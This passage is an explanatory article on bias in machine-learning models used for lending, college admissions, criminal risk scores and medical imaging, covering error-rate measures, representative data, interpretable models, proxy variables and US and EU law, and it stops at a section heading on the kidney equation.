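# Bias in High-Stakes Machine-Learning Decisions, and Whether Representative Data or Interpretable Models Reduce It

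## What do "biased", "representative" and "interpretable" mean for a model that makes decisions about people?

Algorithmic bias is a difference in how well a computer system works, or in the outcomes it produces, for people of different races, sexes, ages or other groups. It matters most when organizations use scores to make important decisions about people, such as whether a court grants bail, a lender grants credit or a hospital offers extra care. Many of those scores now come from machine-learning models, which are formulas that a computer fits to past records. According to the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the subject had become an academic field by the late 1990s. By then, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had classified bias in computer systems by whether it came from social institutions, technical constraints or the setting where people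 use the system.

Two common proposals for reducing bias are to train models on more diverse and representative data and to use models that people can understand. However, "representative" has at least three meanings in common use, and "interpretable" is applied to two quite different things.

### One loan application

Suppose a 24-year-old applies to a bank for a loan. The form and the credit file supply the *inputs*: income, existing debts, missed payments, and years at the current address. The bank also has records of past loans, each with the same inputs and a *label*, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels, on average across all the records. The finished model turns the new applicant's inputs into a *score*,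 here an estimated 60% chance of default.

To turn the score into a decision, the bank picks a *threshold*. If a default costs the bank one and a half times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a default risk of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. A bank interested only in profit would refuse everyone who scores above 40%, including the 24-year-old. A bank with different costs would set a different threshold and might approve the same person on the same score.

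Problems can arise at any of these steps. The bank learns whether a loan is repaid only if it makes the loan, so its records have no outcomes for the people it turned away. The labels may contain systematic errors that disadvantage one group, which is called *label bias*. Sometimes nobody records the outcome that matters, so developers train on a *stand-in label*, such as health spending instead of health need. The inputs may include *proxy variables*, which carry information about race, sex or age even when the model isn't given those facts directly.

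Race, sex and age are *protected attributes*, which are characteristics on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. For US lending, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes the federal rules on consumer credit, gives the list of these attributes that lenders must send to applicants they refuse. The list covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights.

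### Counting errors in two groups

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports base rates for the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan records that fairness researchers use. In that data, 73% of people over 25 were good credit risks, compared with 58% of those aged 25 or younger. If a bad risk counts as a default, the base rates of default are about 27% and 42%.

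A hypothetical bank with those base rates illustrates how the error measures work. It scores 1,000 applicants from each age group. To keep the arithmetic simple, its model gives only three scores, 10%, 30% and 60%. The bank flags applicants who score above 40% for refusal, but during a trial period it lends to everyone so that it can learn how every loan ends.

| | Over 25 | 25 or younger |
|---|---|---|
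| Scored 10% (of whom defaulted) | 450 (45) | 150 (15) |
| Scored 30% (of whom defaulted) | 350 (105) | 350 (105) |
| Scored 60%, flagged (of whom defaulted) | 200 (120) | 500 (300) |
| All applicants (of whom defaulted) | 1,000 (270) | 1,000 (420) |
| Selection rate: flagged, out of all applicants | 200/1,000 = 20% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| False positive rate: flagged, out of those who repaid | 80/730 = 11% | 200/580 = 34% |
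| True positive rate: flagged, out of those who defaulted | 120/270 = 44% | 300/420 = 71% |
| Precision: defaulted, out of those flagged | 120/200 = 60% | 300/500 = 60% |

Default is the positive outcome, so a false positive is a person whom the model flags but who would have repaid. The model flags younger repayers three times as often as older ones. But its precision is the same for both groups, and it has perfect *calibration*, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of default in both groups. Among older applicants who scored 30%, 105 in 350 defaulted, which is 30%, and the default rate was the same among younger applicants with that score. The same holds for scores of 10% and 60%.

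The *equal-opportunity gap* is the difference between two groups' true positive rates, and it depends on which outcome counts as positive, even when the decisions are the same. With default as the positive outcome, the true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the bank catches, and the gap is 27 percentage points. Ceccon and colleagues instead count the desirable outcome as positive, so the rate is the share of reliable payers whom the bank approves. It approves 89.0% of them in the older group and 65.5% in the younger, a gap of 23.5 points.

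The bank can also change these rates without changing the model. If it lowers the threshold to 20%, it flags the middle band too. The false positive rates rise to 45% and 77%, and the gap between them widens from 23.5 points to 32. The true positive rates rise to 83% and 96%, and the gap between them shrinks from 27 points to 13. Anyone who reports that such a change made a model fairer therefore has to specify the measure.

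All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that 60 of the 300 recorded defaults among flagged younger applicants were bookkeeping errors, and those borrowers had in fact repaid. True precision for the group would then be 48%, and its true false positive rate 41%. The bank's table would still show 60% and 34%, because it is calculated from the faulty records.

### Disparity and unfairness

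The table shows a *disparity*, a measured difference between groups. Whether the disparity is unfair is a judgment, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about it. Younger applicants who would have repaid can object that the bank refuses them three times as often as older applicants who would have repaid. The bank can reply that a score of 60% means the same thing for everyone. Both claims are true of the same 2,000 decisions. The same conflict led to a public dispute over risk scores in criminal justice.

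Researchers have no agreed definition of fairness, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry. Some definitions compare groups. For example, demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. Other definitions compare individuals. They require that similar people receive similar outcomes, or that a person's outcome would be the same if their race or sex were different and all other relevant facts were unchanged.

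Equalizing a metric across groups also doesn't necessarily help anyone. The invented bank could equalize its two false positive rates by refusing about 172 more older applicants who would have repaid, which would leave younger applicants no better off. The encyclopedia entry reports that fairness methods often work this way, and describes a counter-proposal called "leveling up", in which designers set a minimum standard that the system must meet for every group.

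In 2026, a US regulator narrowed its definition of illegal discrimination in lending. Under *disparate-impact liability*, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate, by using practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For decades Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognized this form of liability through an "effects test". On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the test, on the grounds that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

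The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-housing advocates and others had sued in Washington in May, but according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit in Boston's federal district on October 29; Rouzer's account of it is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. As of early December 2026 the revised rule binds lenders. So a disparity like the one in the table, with no evidence of intent, no longer breaches Regulation B, though a court may yet restore the older test. (Age was always a special case, since the Act lets lenders consider it in certain scoring systems.)

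### Three meanings of "representative"

Ceccon and colleagues describe a representative data set, in the usual sense, as one that can support an accurate model for the target population. That names the goal without settling how many records a developer needs, or from whom. In practice people mean one of these:

- *Matching the population.* Each group's share of the training data equals its share of the people on whom the model will be used. *Under-representation* is a shortfall from that share. The German Credit data hold 810 people over 25 and 190 who are younger. That suits a bank with 19% younger applicants and under-represents them badly at a bank that serves students.
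- *Equal numbers per group.* The developer wants 500 and 500, whatever the population looks like. The fraction of a fixed training budget that comes from a given group is its *subgroup allocation*, here 50%. With the budget fixed, every younger borrower added to the data displaces an older one.
- *Enough cases of each group to learn from.* What counts is the absolute number, and the number with each outcome. Only 80 of the 190 younger people in the German data were bad risks.

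A group can make up a small share of the data and still supply many cases. A group that makes up 1% of ten million records supplies 100,000, while the younger borrowers in the German data have a far larger share but far fewer cases. The shortage affects testing as well as training. Ceccon and colleagues set aside a tenth of each such data set as a test set, which here contains about 19 younger people, about 8 of them bad risks. If the model correctly identifies one more or one fewer of those 8, the measured true positive rate (with default as the positive outcome) shifts by about 12 points. How many cases are enough depends on how many inputs the model uses and how differently they relate to the outcome in each group.

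The case for representative data is that training reduces average error, and a large group affects an average more than a small one does. If an adjustment would prevent 20 errors among the 810 older borrowers and cause 15 new ones among the 190 younger borrowers, total errors fall by 5 and the algorithm makes the adjustment. More records from the younger group would change that sum. They would not correct a wrong label, though, and they would add to the error if they came from the same faulty bookkeeping.

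### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A person can read and follow the whole calculation of an *interpretable model*. One simple kind is the points table, which lenders have long used. In this invented table, more points indicate a safer borrower, and the pass mark is 60.

| | Most points available | This applicant | Average among those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 15 | 30 |
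| Income relative to debts | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Years at current address | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 62 |

The applicant fails by 10 points, and anyone can see why. Their score for payment history is 15 points below the average for people who barely passed, and their score for years at the address is 4 points below. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts this comparison as one way to identify the reasons for a refusal.

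Other models are too large for a person to follow. A lender may combine hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a prediction that a second procedure produces afterwards, for instance by altering one input at a time and recording how far the score moves. This explanation is an estimate of what the model did, so it can be incomplete or wrong, even though it may look just like the points table, which is the calculation itself. Writers on "explainable AI" often don't distinguish the two.

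People propose interpretable models as a remedy for bias because a reader can find an input that the model should not use. Thirty of the 100 points above depend on years at the current address, and a 24-year-old has had little time to earn them. A loan officer who notices this can ask whether the factor predicts default or mostly tracks age, and an applicant can challenge a false entry. But a points table doesn't show how often the model makes errors for each group, so someone still has to count outcomes to find out.

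### What the law requires

European and US law between them call for both remedies. The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 10* page says the training, validation and testing data for such systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system is meant to be used. Providers must also examine the data for bias and identify gaps. The article does not specify which meaning of "representative" applies, though it does not require equal numbers, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that regulation does not define adequate bias management. These requirements do not bind lenders yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July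 2026, citing late technical standards among its reasons. The high-risk rules now apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of individual decisions, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so its force before December 2027 is uncertain.

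In the US, Regulation B entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient. The reasons must match the factors that the lender actually scored, however complex the model. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows, but the duty itself remains, and the agency's summary of the April 2026 rule mentions no change to it. The duty is modest, though, because a lender need not disclose the model or describe how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

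## How does under-representation in training data lead to unequal errors?

Training reduces average error, so the larger group has more influence on the finished model, as the older borrowers did in the German Credit data. If 90% of the records come from group A and 10% from group B, cutting A's error by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.9 points, and the same improvement for B lowers it by 0.1. According to *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English-language learners, each time the algorithm adjusts the model during training, a group's influence on the adjustment is proportional to its share of the records.

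Under-representation does no harm if one rule suits everyone. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt pointed out in his 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* that when two groups form one homogeneous population, extra records from either may help both. Harm arises when the same input predicts different outcomes in different groups. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting college performance from SAT scores. Suppose students in the majority hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best result, while minority students do not. A given score then predicts better college results for a minority student than for a majority student, and a model that cannot fit both groups will fit the majority.

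### One cut-off for two groups

In a simplified version of that case, with invented numbers, test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups. In group A, everyone who scores above 5 would graduate and nobody below 5 would. In group B, whose members had no tutors, the true cut-off is 3. All the labels are correct. The college's model applies one cut-off to everyone and admits the students who score above it.

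A cut-off *c* between 3 and 5 is too low for group A and too high for group B. The college wrongly admits the A students scoring between *c* and 5, who make up (5 − *c*)/10 of their group, and wrongly rejects the B students scoring between 3 and *c*, who make up (*c* − 3)/10 of theirs. A cut-off below 3 or above 5 only adds errors.

| Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Average error, 90% A | Average error, 50% A |
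|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

When group A makes up 90% of the training data, the best cut-off is 5. The model then makes no errors in group A but misclassifies 20% of group B, all of them students who would have graduated. If graduating is the positive outcome, the true positive rate is 100% in A and 71% in B (50 of every 70 graduates), an equal-opportunity gap of 29 points. The average error is only 2%, so a developer who checked only that figure would think the model worked well. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average error that hides a high error in a small group. It also describes how the disparity can grow if people whom a system serves badly stop using it, because their share of the next training set then shrinks.

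Collecting more records in the same proportions would not help, because a model trained on ten million of them would still set the cut-off at 5. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove a more general result. Under their conditions, unequal group sizes alone create an equal-opportunity gap, even in large samples, and the gap grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half. One condition is that, just below the cut-off, members of the smaller group are more likely to have the positive outcome than members of the larger group with the same inputs. This is true of the B students who score between 3 and 5. If B's true cut-off were 7, the model would still be wrong about 20% of B students, but the errors would all be students the college wrongly admitted.

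Suppose the college trains on equal numbers from each group. Every cut-off from 3 to 5 then has the same average error of 10%, because lowering the cut-off adds as many errors in A as it removes in B. Balancing the data only moves errors between the groups, and it does so only once B's share reaches half. Below that, the best cut-off stays at 5 and B's error stays at 20%. Reweighting the data instead, so that each B record counts nine times, gives the same result because B again has half of the total weight.

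As with the bank's threshold, the result depends on which measure is used. At a cut-off of 3, the college admits every applicant from both groups who would graduate, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero. But it also admits 40% of the group A applicants who would not graduate, and no such applicants from group B. If 90% of applicants are still from group A, the college's overall error rate rises from 2% to 18%.

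A model with a separate cut-off for each group makes no errors, but developers often can't use one. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) notes that people commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out different models for different groups, and that US employment law discourages them in hiring. Separate cut-offs can also be hard to apply in practice because, as Hardt observes, minorities overlap and there is often no straightforward way to determine who belongs to which.

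### Bias, variance and noise

Group B's errors in that example come from the form of the model. A group can also have high error because the training data include too few of its members, or because the inputs contain too little information about them. These problems need different remedies, and *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) provides a way to distinguish them.

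Imagine that a developer draws many training sets of the same size from the same population and trains a model on each. For any one person, the *main prediction* is the prediction that most of these models make. The *optimal prediction* is the best that anyone could make from that person's inputs and group. A group's expected error then has three parts:

error = bias + variance + noise

*Bias* is the error that occurs where the main prediction differs from the optimal one. This statistical sense is much narrower than "algorithmic bias". All of B's 20% error is bias. With plenty of data, the single cut-off is 5 whichever students are in the sample, so only a different kind of model can do better.

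*Variance* is the error that arises because a model depends on the particular cases in its training set, and it shrinks as cases are added. Suppose the college is allowed a second cut-off for B, and puts it halfway between the highest-scoring B student who dropped out and the lowest-scoring one who graduated. With 10 B students in the data, this cut-off will miss the true value of 3 by almost half a point on average, which misclassifies about 5% of the group. With 100 B students, about 0.5% are misclassified.

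*Noise* is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. If some students leave college because of illnesses that the inputs don't capture, collecting more data of the same kind will not reduce this error, but better inputs might. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes noise as irreducible, which is correct as long as the inputs stay the same.

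For yes-or-no predictions, the sum of bias, variance and noise needs a correction. Where the main prediction is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance reduces the error there, and Chen and colleagues subtract it. They also scale the noise term. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in the three terms, and these differences can partly cancel out.

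Chen and colleagues applied this to census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a different share of high earners among women than among men, and this gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. So variance caused a good part of the gap. But their fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

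The smaller group sometimes fared better. Men made up two-thirds of the census records, yet the model made more errors on men overall. The likely reason is noise, which one method estimated at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients showed a similar pattern. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up about 3% of the total and White patients about 71%. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its error unless the groups are similar in other respects.

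In the intensive-care data, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues estimated that data from more patients would not reduce the error, and recommended adding inputs such as laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

A developer can't directly observe how much of a model's error comes from bias, variance or noise. Variance is the easiest to estimate, by retraining the model on resampled data. Bias and noise are much harder to estimate because nobody knows the optimal prediction. Hardt gave the example of a model with a 5% error rate. The errors might reflect unavoidable uncertainty, or the model might be perfect for most people and no better than a coin toss for a small group. Comparing two models is easier because noise is the same for both and cancels out.

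A flexible model can also behave like the single cut-off if training ends too soon. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, show that training tends to fit the majority's pattern first and the minority's only much later. In one test, they trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then continued on the full data set, in which the minority made up about 3%. The classifier needed another 469 passes through the data, on average, to reach the model that takes the minority into account, although the two models' internal numbers differed by only about 0.6%. Many developers train for a few hundred passes in total, and in such cases longer training may help a minority without new data.

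### How quickly does error fall as a group's data grows?

Where variance is the problem, a developer will want to know how many more cases are worth collecting. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula, or *scaling law*, for the error in a group *g*:

error in *g* ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

- n_g is the number of training records from group *g*, and n is the total number from all groups.
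- σ² sets how much error is due to a shortage of the group's own records, and p how quickly that error falls as n_g grows.
- τ² and q do the same for records from any group. They cover whatever the groups have in common.
- δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. It contains the noise and any lasting bias.

The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, but this example uses the same invented values for both: σ² and τ² are 1, p and q are ½, and δ is 5%. The developer can collect 10,000 records in total, so the τ term is always 1%.

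| Records from B | Records from A | Error in B | Error in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| 400 | 9,600 | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 1,600 | 8,400 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| 6,400 | 3,600 | 7.3% | 7.7% |

At the top of the table, replacing 300 A records with B records cuts B's error by 5 points and barely raises A's. At the bottom, replacing another 4,800 cuts B's error by just over one point and raises A's by about half a point.

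The training set that minimizes the overall error rate can contain a larger share of a minority group than the population does. Rolf and colleagues prove that, under their formula, each group's best share of the training set is proportional to (population share × σ²) raised to the power 1/(p + 1). If B makes up 10% of the population, the values above give B about 19% of the records. Compared with a 10% allocation, this lowers B's error by 0.85 points and barely changes the overall error rate.

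In the college example, however, giving B more weight greatly increased the overall error. This is compatible with the scaling law, which represents lasting bias by δ and treats δ as fixed whatever the mix of records. The law therefore assumes that the model can serve both groups if it has enough cases. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that when a model suits only the majority, a better model may be preferable to more minority data.

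Reweighting also helps less when the problem is variance, because twenty records counted ten times each still describe only twenty people. Rolf and colleagues warn that heavy weights on a badly under-represented group can make a model's error estimates unstable. In their experiments, reweighting helped less than a well-chosen allocation of training data among groups.

A shortage of records from one group does not necessarily raise that group's error more than the other's. Fallah and colleagues studied linear models shared by two groups, A and B, where the developer decides separately how much each group's error should count. Because both groups get the same model, a shortage of B records makes predictions worse for A too. If the inputs vary in the same way in both groups and the developer knows how they vary, the expected extra error is the same for both, even when B supplied far fewer records.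 Collecting equal numbers of records is therefore not always best. When outcomes are noisier in one group, that group should usually supply more of the records. A roughly even split makes sense when the inputs predict outcomes very differently in the two groups and the developer has no other source of information about how the inputs vary.

The scaling law may be of limited use in guiding data collection. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to five data sets and got very different exponents. For images of animals, p was 0.47, so doubling their number would cut the σ term by 28%. For women in census income data, p was 0.018, and doubling would cut it by about 1%. They cautioned against taking such estimates literally, and in one of their experiments the law's recommendations depended heavily on the sample used to fit it. They drew ten random pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to calculate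 what share of a new set of 40,000 reviews should come from one of two genres. The recommended share ranged from nearly zero to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) later ran into the same problem in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, when they used the same fitting procedure on chest X-rays. For one sex, the estimate of τ was about 3,100 with a standard deviation of about 13,700, which makes it useless, and small changes in the data produced quite different fits. They think the main reason is that some groups, including men and women in this data set, gained nothing from a larger share of the training data. If a group's error stays flat as its share grows, many combinations of σ and p fit it equally well. They used straight lines instead, which show whether a group's accuracy depends on its share but not where the returns diminish.

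## How do proxy variables bring race or sex into a model that is never told them?

Collecting more records does not remove inputs that may reveal a protected attribute. A lender that deletes race from its application form still has each applicant's name and address, which may act as proxies for race. Proxy variables are a different problem from stand-in labels, such as health spending used for health need or arrests used for crime. A developer can delete a proxy and retrain the model, but must find a better record of the outcome to replace a stand-in label.

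### A model that sees only the area

Suppose a bank has records on equal numbers of borrowers from groups A and B. In group B, 80% live in area 1 and 20% in area 2. In group A, the shares are reversed. The recorded default rate is 20% for B and 10% for A, and within each group it is the same in both areas. So if the bank knew a borrower's group, also knowing the area would not help it predict default.

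The bank gives its model only the area. Because the groups are equal in size, 80% of the borrowers in area 1 belong to B, and the model predicts the average for each area:

- Area 1: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%
- Area 2: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

If the bank refuses everyone whose predicted default rate is above 15%, it refuses everyone in area 1, which is 80% of B and 20% of A, although the model never saw anyone's group. The false positive rates are also 80% for B and 20% for A, because the bank refuses the same share of those who would have repaid. The A borrowers in area 1 have a default rate of only 10%, but the bank refuses them too because their neighbors raise the area's average above the limit.

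This happens only because area is correlated with group and recorded default rates differ between the groups. If both groups had a recorded default rate of 15%, the model would predict 15% in every area, however segregated the city was.

### Measuring the strength of a proxy

A developer can test how well the protected attribute can be predicted from the inputs by training a second model to do so. Its performance is usually measured by the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

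In the bank's case, the probability that a random B borrower lives in area 1 and a random A borrower lives in area 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that the two live in the same area is 0.32, and these ties count half, which adds 0.16. The AUC for predicting a borrower's group from their area is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Ceccon and colleagues measured proxies this way in several data sets. The German Credit inputs predicted whether someone was over 25 with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC was 0.69 for predicting the race of Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and 0.998 for predicting sex from chest X-rays.

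A model's inputs can predict race better together than any one of them does alone. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York City courts released before trial. The type of charge accounted for 2.5% of the variation in race, and no other single characteristic, such as age or number of past convictions, accounted for more than about 2%. All the inputs together accounted for 8.5%.

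They also trained a model to predict missed court dates, with and without race. With race included, the model predicted that Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a date than otherwise similar white defendants, and a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points. Without race, the same charge lowered it by 7.2 points. White defendants faced that charge three times as often as Black defendants, so in the model without race, the charge partly served as a proxy for race.

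In a linear model like this one, the average gap in predictions that the proxies create equals the direct effect of race multiplied by the share of the variation in race that the other inputs explain. For the bank, that is 10 points × 36%, or 3.6 points. In New York, it is 3.5 points × 8.5%, or about 0.3 points. A gap that small can still matter to people close to a threshold. Yang and Dobbie consider the proxy effects in commonly used tools substantial, and report that removing them would considerably reduce the number of Black defendants detained.

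### Race in medical images

Some inputs reveal a protected attribute in ways that people can't see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists had generally assumed nobody could do. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including on data sets not used for training. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

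They then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing bone-density information from the images made little difference. The signal was also spread across the image. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and the models still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. A hospital therefore has no way to remove race from an X-ray comparable to a lender removing the address from a form.

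Gichoya and colleagues trained these models to recognize race, however, and a model trained to find disease may not use the same information. In 2023, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reported that one disease-detection model identified X-rays with no abnormal finding with an AUC of 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for both Asian and Black patients. The model therefore ranked patients about equally well within each group. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates at a shared threshold.

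### Neighborhoods in criminal risk scores

The bank's address was an extreme case because it had no predictive value within either group, but real neighborhoods may have nearly as little. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) examined the COMPAS scores of 4,775 men arrested in Broward County, Florida. The company that sells COMPAS does not publish its formula, so Jabri estimated how much the scores varied with features of each man's neighborhood, such as its poverty rate and racial makeup, and subtracted that part. In the results below, the positive outcome is a new arrest within two years.

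| | Neighborhood part removed | Actual COMPAS score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all defendants | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| False positive rate, Black | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| False positive rate, white | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| True positive rate, Black | 70.1% | 71.9% |
| True positive rate, white | 51.0% | 45.8% |

The neighborhood part improved accuracy by 0.3 points and widened the gap in false positive rates from about 20 points to 29. It also accounted for between 19% and 24% of the difference between the average scores of Black and white defendants. However, Jabri could not see the tool's real inputs, which also include answers to questions about matters like friends' criminal records. Some of the apparent effect of neighborhood may come from those answers, so deleting the address might achieve less than the table suggests.

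Other research also found that neighborhood data adds little to prediction. *Examining Whether Practical Measures of Neighborhood Characteristics Improve Correctional Risk Assessment Tools* (2022) added neighborhood data to an Ohio tool for 10,548 people under community supervision and found no significant improvement in five of six models. In *Recidivism in Context*, Jacobs, Ashcraft and colleagues pooled 48 estimates of how much neighborhood disadvantage adds to other risk factors and found a combined effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant.

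Criminal history is a harder case. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016) found that it accounted for 66% of the difference between Black and white offenders' average scores on another risk tool, the PCRA, but argues that it is an intermediate step between race and future arrest rather than a proxy for race. Jabri's data support part of this argument. Removing past offenses from a model of rearrest cut a standard measure of its fit from 0.097 to 0.054, while removing the neighborhood variables cut it only to 0.094. So criminal history does help predict arrests. But a history of arrests also reflects where police patrol, and predictive value alone is not enough to decide whether a court should use it.

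### Does deleting race or its proxies help?

Proxies for race remain after race itself is deleted, as they did in the bank's model. Deleting every input correlated with race would remove them, but Yang and Dobbie found that every input they tested in New York was correlated with race, so this would leave nothing to predict from.

They propose two alternatives that use race in training but not in scoring. In the first, the developer trains the model with race included, so that the other inputs no longer absorb its effect, and then enters the same average value of race for everyone when scoring. In the second, the developer trains the model only on white people's records and applies it to everybody. The bank's example, with A as the white group, shows what each choice would do.

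| What the bank does | Predicted default for B | Predicted default for A | Refused at a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model the area only | 18% or 12%, by area | 18% or 12%, by area | 80% of B, 20% of A |
| Gives it the area and the group | 20% | 10% | All of B, none of A |
| Deletes the area and the group | 15% | 15% | Nobody |
| Trains with the group, then enters an average | 15% | 15% | Nobody |
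| Trains on A's records only | 10% | 10% | Nobody |

The last three rows give the same decisions because area has no predictive value of its own here. If the bank also had records of missed payments, deleting everything correlated with group would probably discard them, while Yang and Dobbie's methods would keep what they reveal about default within a group. The drawback is poorer calibration. A score of 15% would correspond to a default rate of 20% in B and 10% in A, so the bank would be lending to B despite a default rate above its limit.

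### The argument for telling the model

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that "blinding" a model to race can harm the people this is supposed to protect. In their view, an organization that cares about fairness should make the most accurate predictions it can, using race if that helps, and then account for fairness when deciding how to use them, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

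A hypothetical college shows why including group membership in a model can improve its decisions. Suppose that school grades better predict how group A students will do, and test scores better predict how group B students will do. Two group B students compete for one place. The first has a test score of 8 and school grades of 4, and the second has a test score of 5 and school grades of 9. A model without group membership as an input weighs both measures equally, predicts 6 and 7, and picks the second student. A model with that input relies on the test, predicts 8 and 5, and picks the first student, who will do better.

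Group B gets the same number of places either way, but the college has chosen a stronger student. The same reasoning applies to any mix of groups the college wants. The college can also use the gain to admit more B students without lowering the average performance of its intake. In an analysis of college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race could increase both equity and efficiency.

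The argument holds only if the labels are right, since a model given the group can also learn label errors specific to that group. There must also be enough records to learn how the inputs relate to the outcome in each group. Most importantly, the organization must be willing and able to treat the groups differently when it decides. The bank with a single 15% limit did not do this, and giving its model the group raised refusals in B from 80% to 100%.

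### Legal and moral objections

US law makes that last condition hard to meet. When a government body classifies people by race, the Equal Protection Clause subjects the policy to "strict scrutiny", which requires it to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest. Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020 that courts had not yet applied these principles to predictive algorithms, but that all the commonly used criminal-justice tools left race out. Universities could still count race as a "plus factor" in admissions then, but the Supreme Court ended this in 2023 in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) notes that colleges must now remove race from the parts of the process that considered it. The ruling therefore obstructs the approach that Kleinberg and colleagues recommended, which they illustrated with college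 admissions.

Using race only in training is less clearly unlawful. Yang and Dobbie argue that it respects equal protection because its only purpose is to stop race from affecting anyone's score. Some scholars defend such methods as a form of affirmative action. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, in the *California Law Review*, points out that these scholars implicitly concede that the methods discriminate against white people. That concession would make the methods harder to defend after the Harvard ruling.

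There is also a moral objection, even to accurate predictions. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Race is Not Biology* (2025) describes an influential medical article on race in clinical formulas. The article argued that racial differences in large data sets often reflect the effects of racism on health, and that clinicians who build race into their tools may come to see disparities as "immutable facts rather than as injustices that require intervention". This objection disputes whether a correct average for a group is a good reason to treat one of its members differently, not whether Kleinberg and colleagues are right about accuracy.

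### Removing race from the kidney equation

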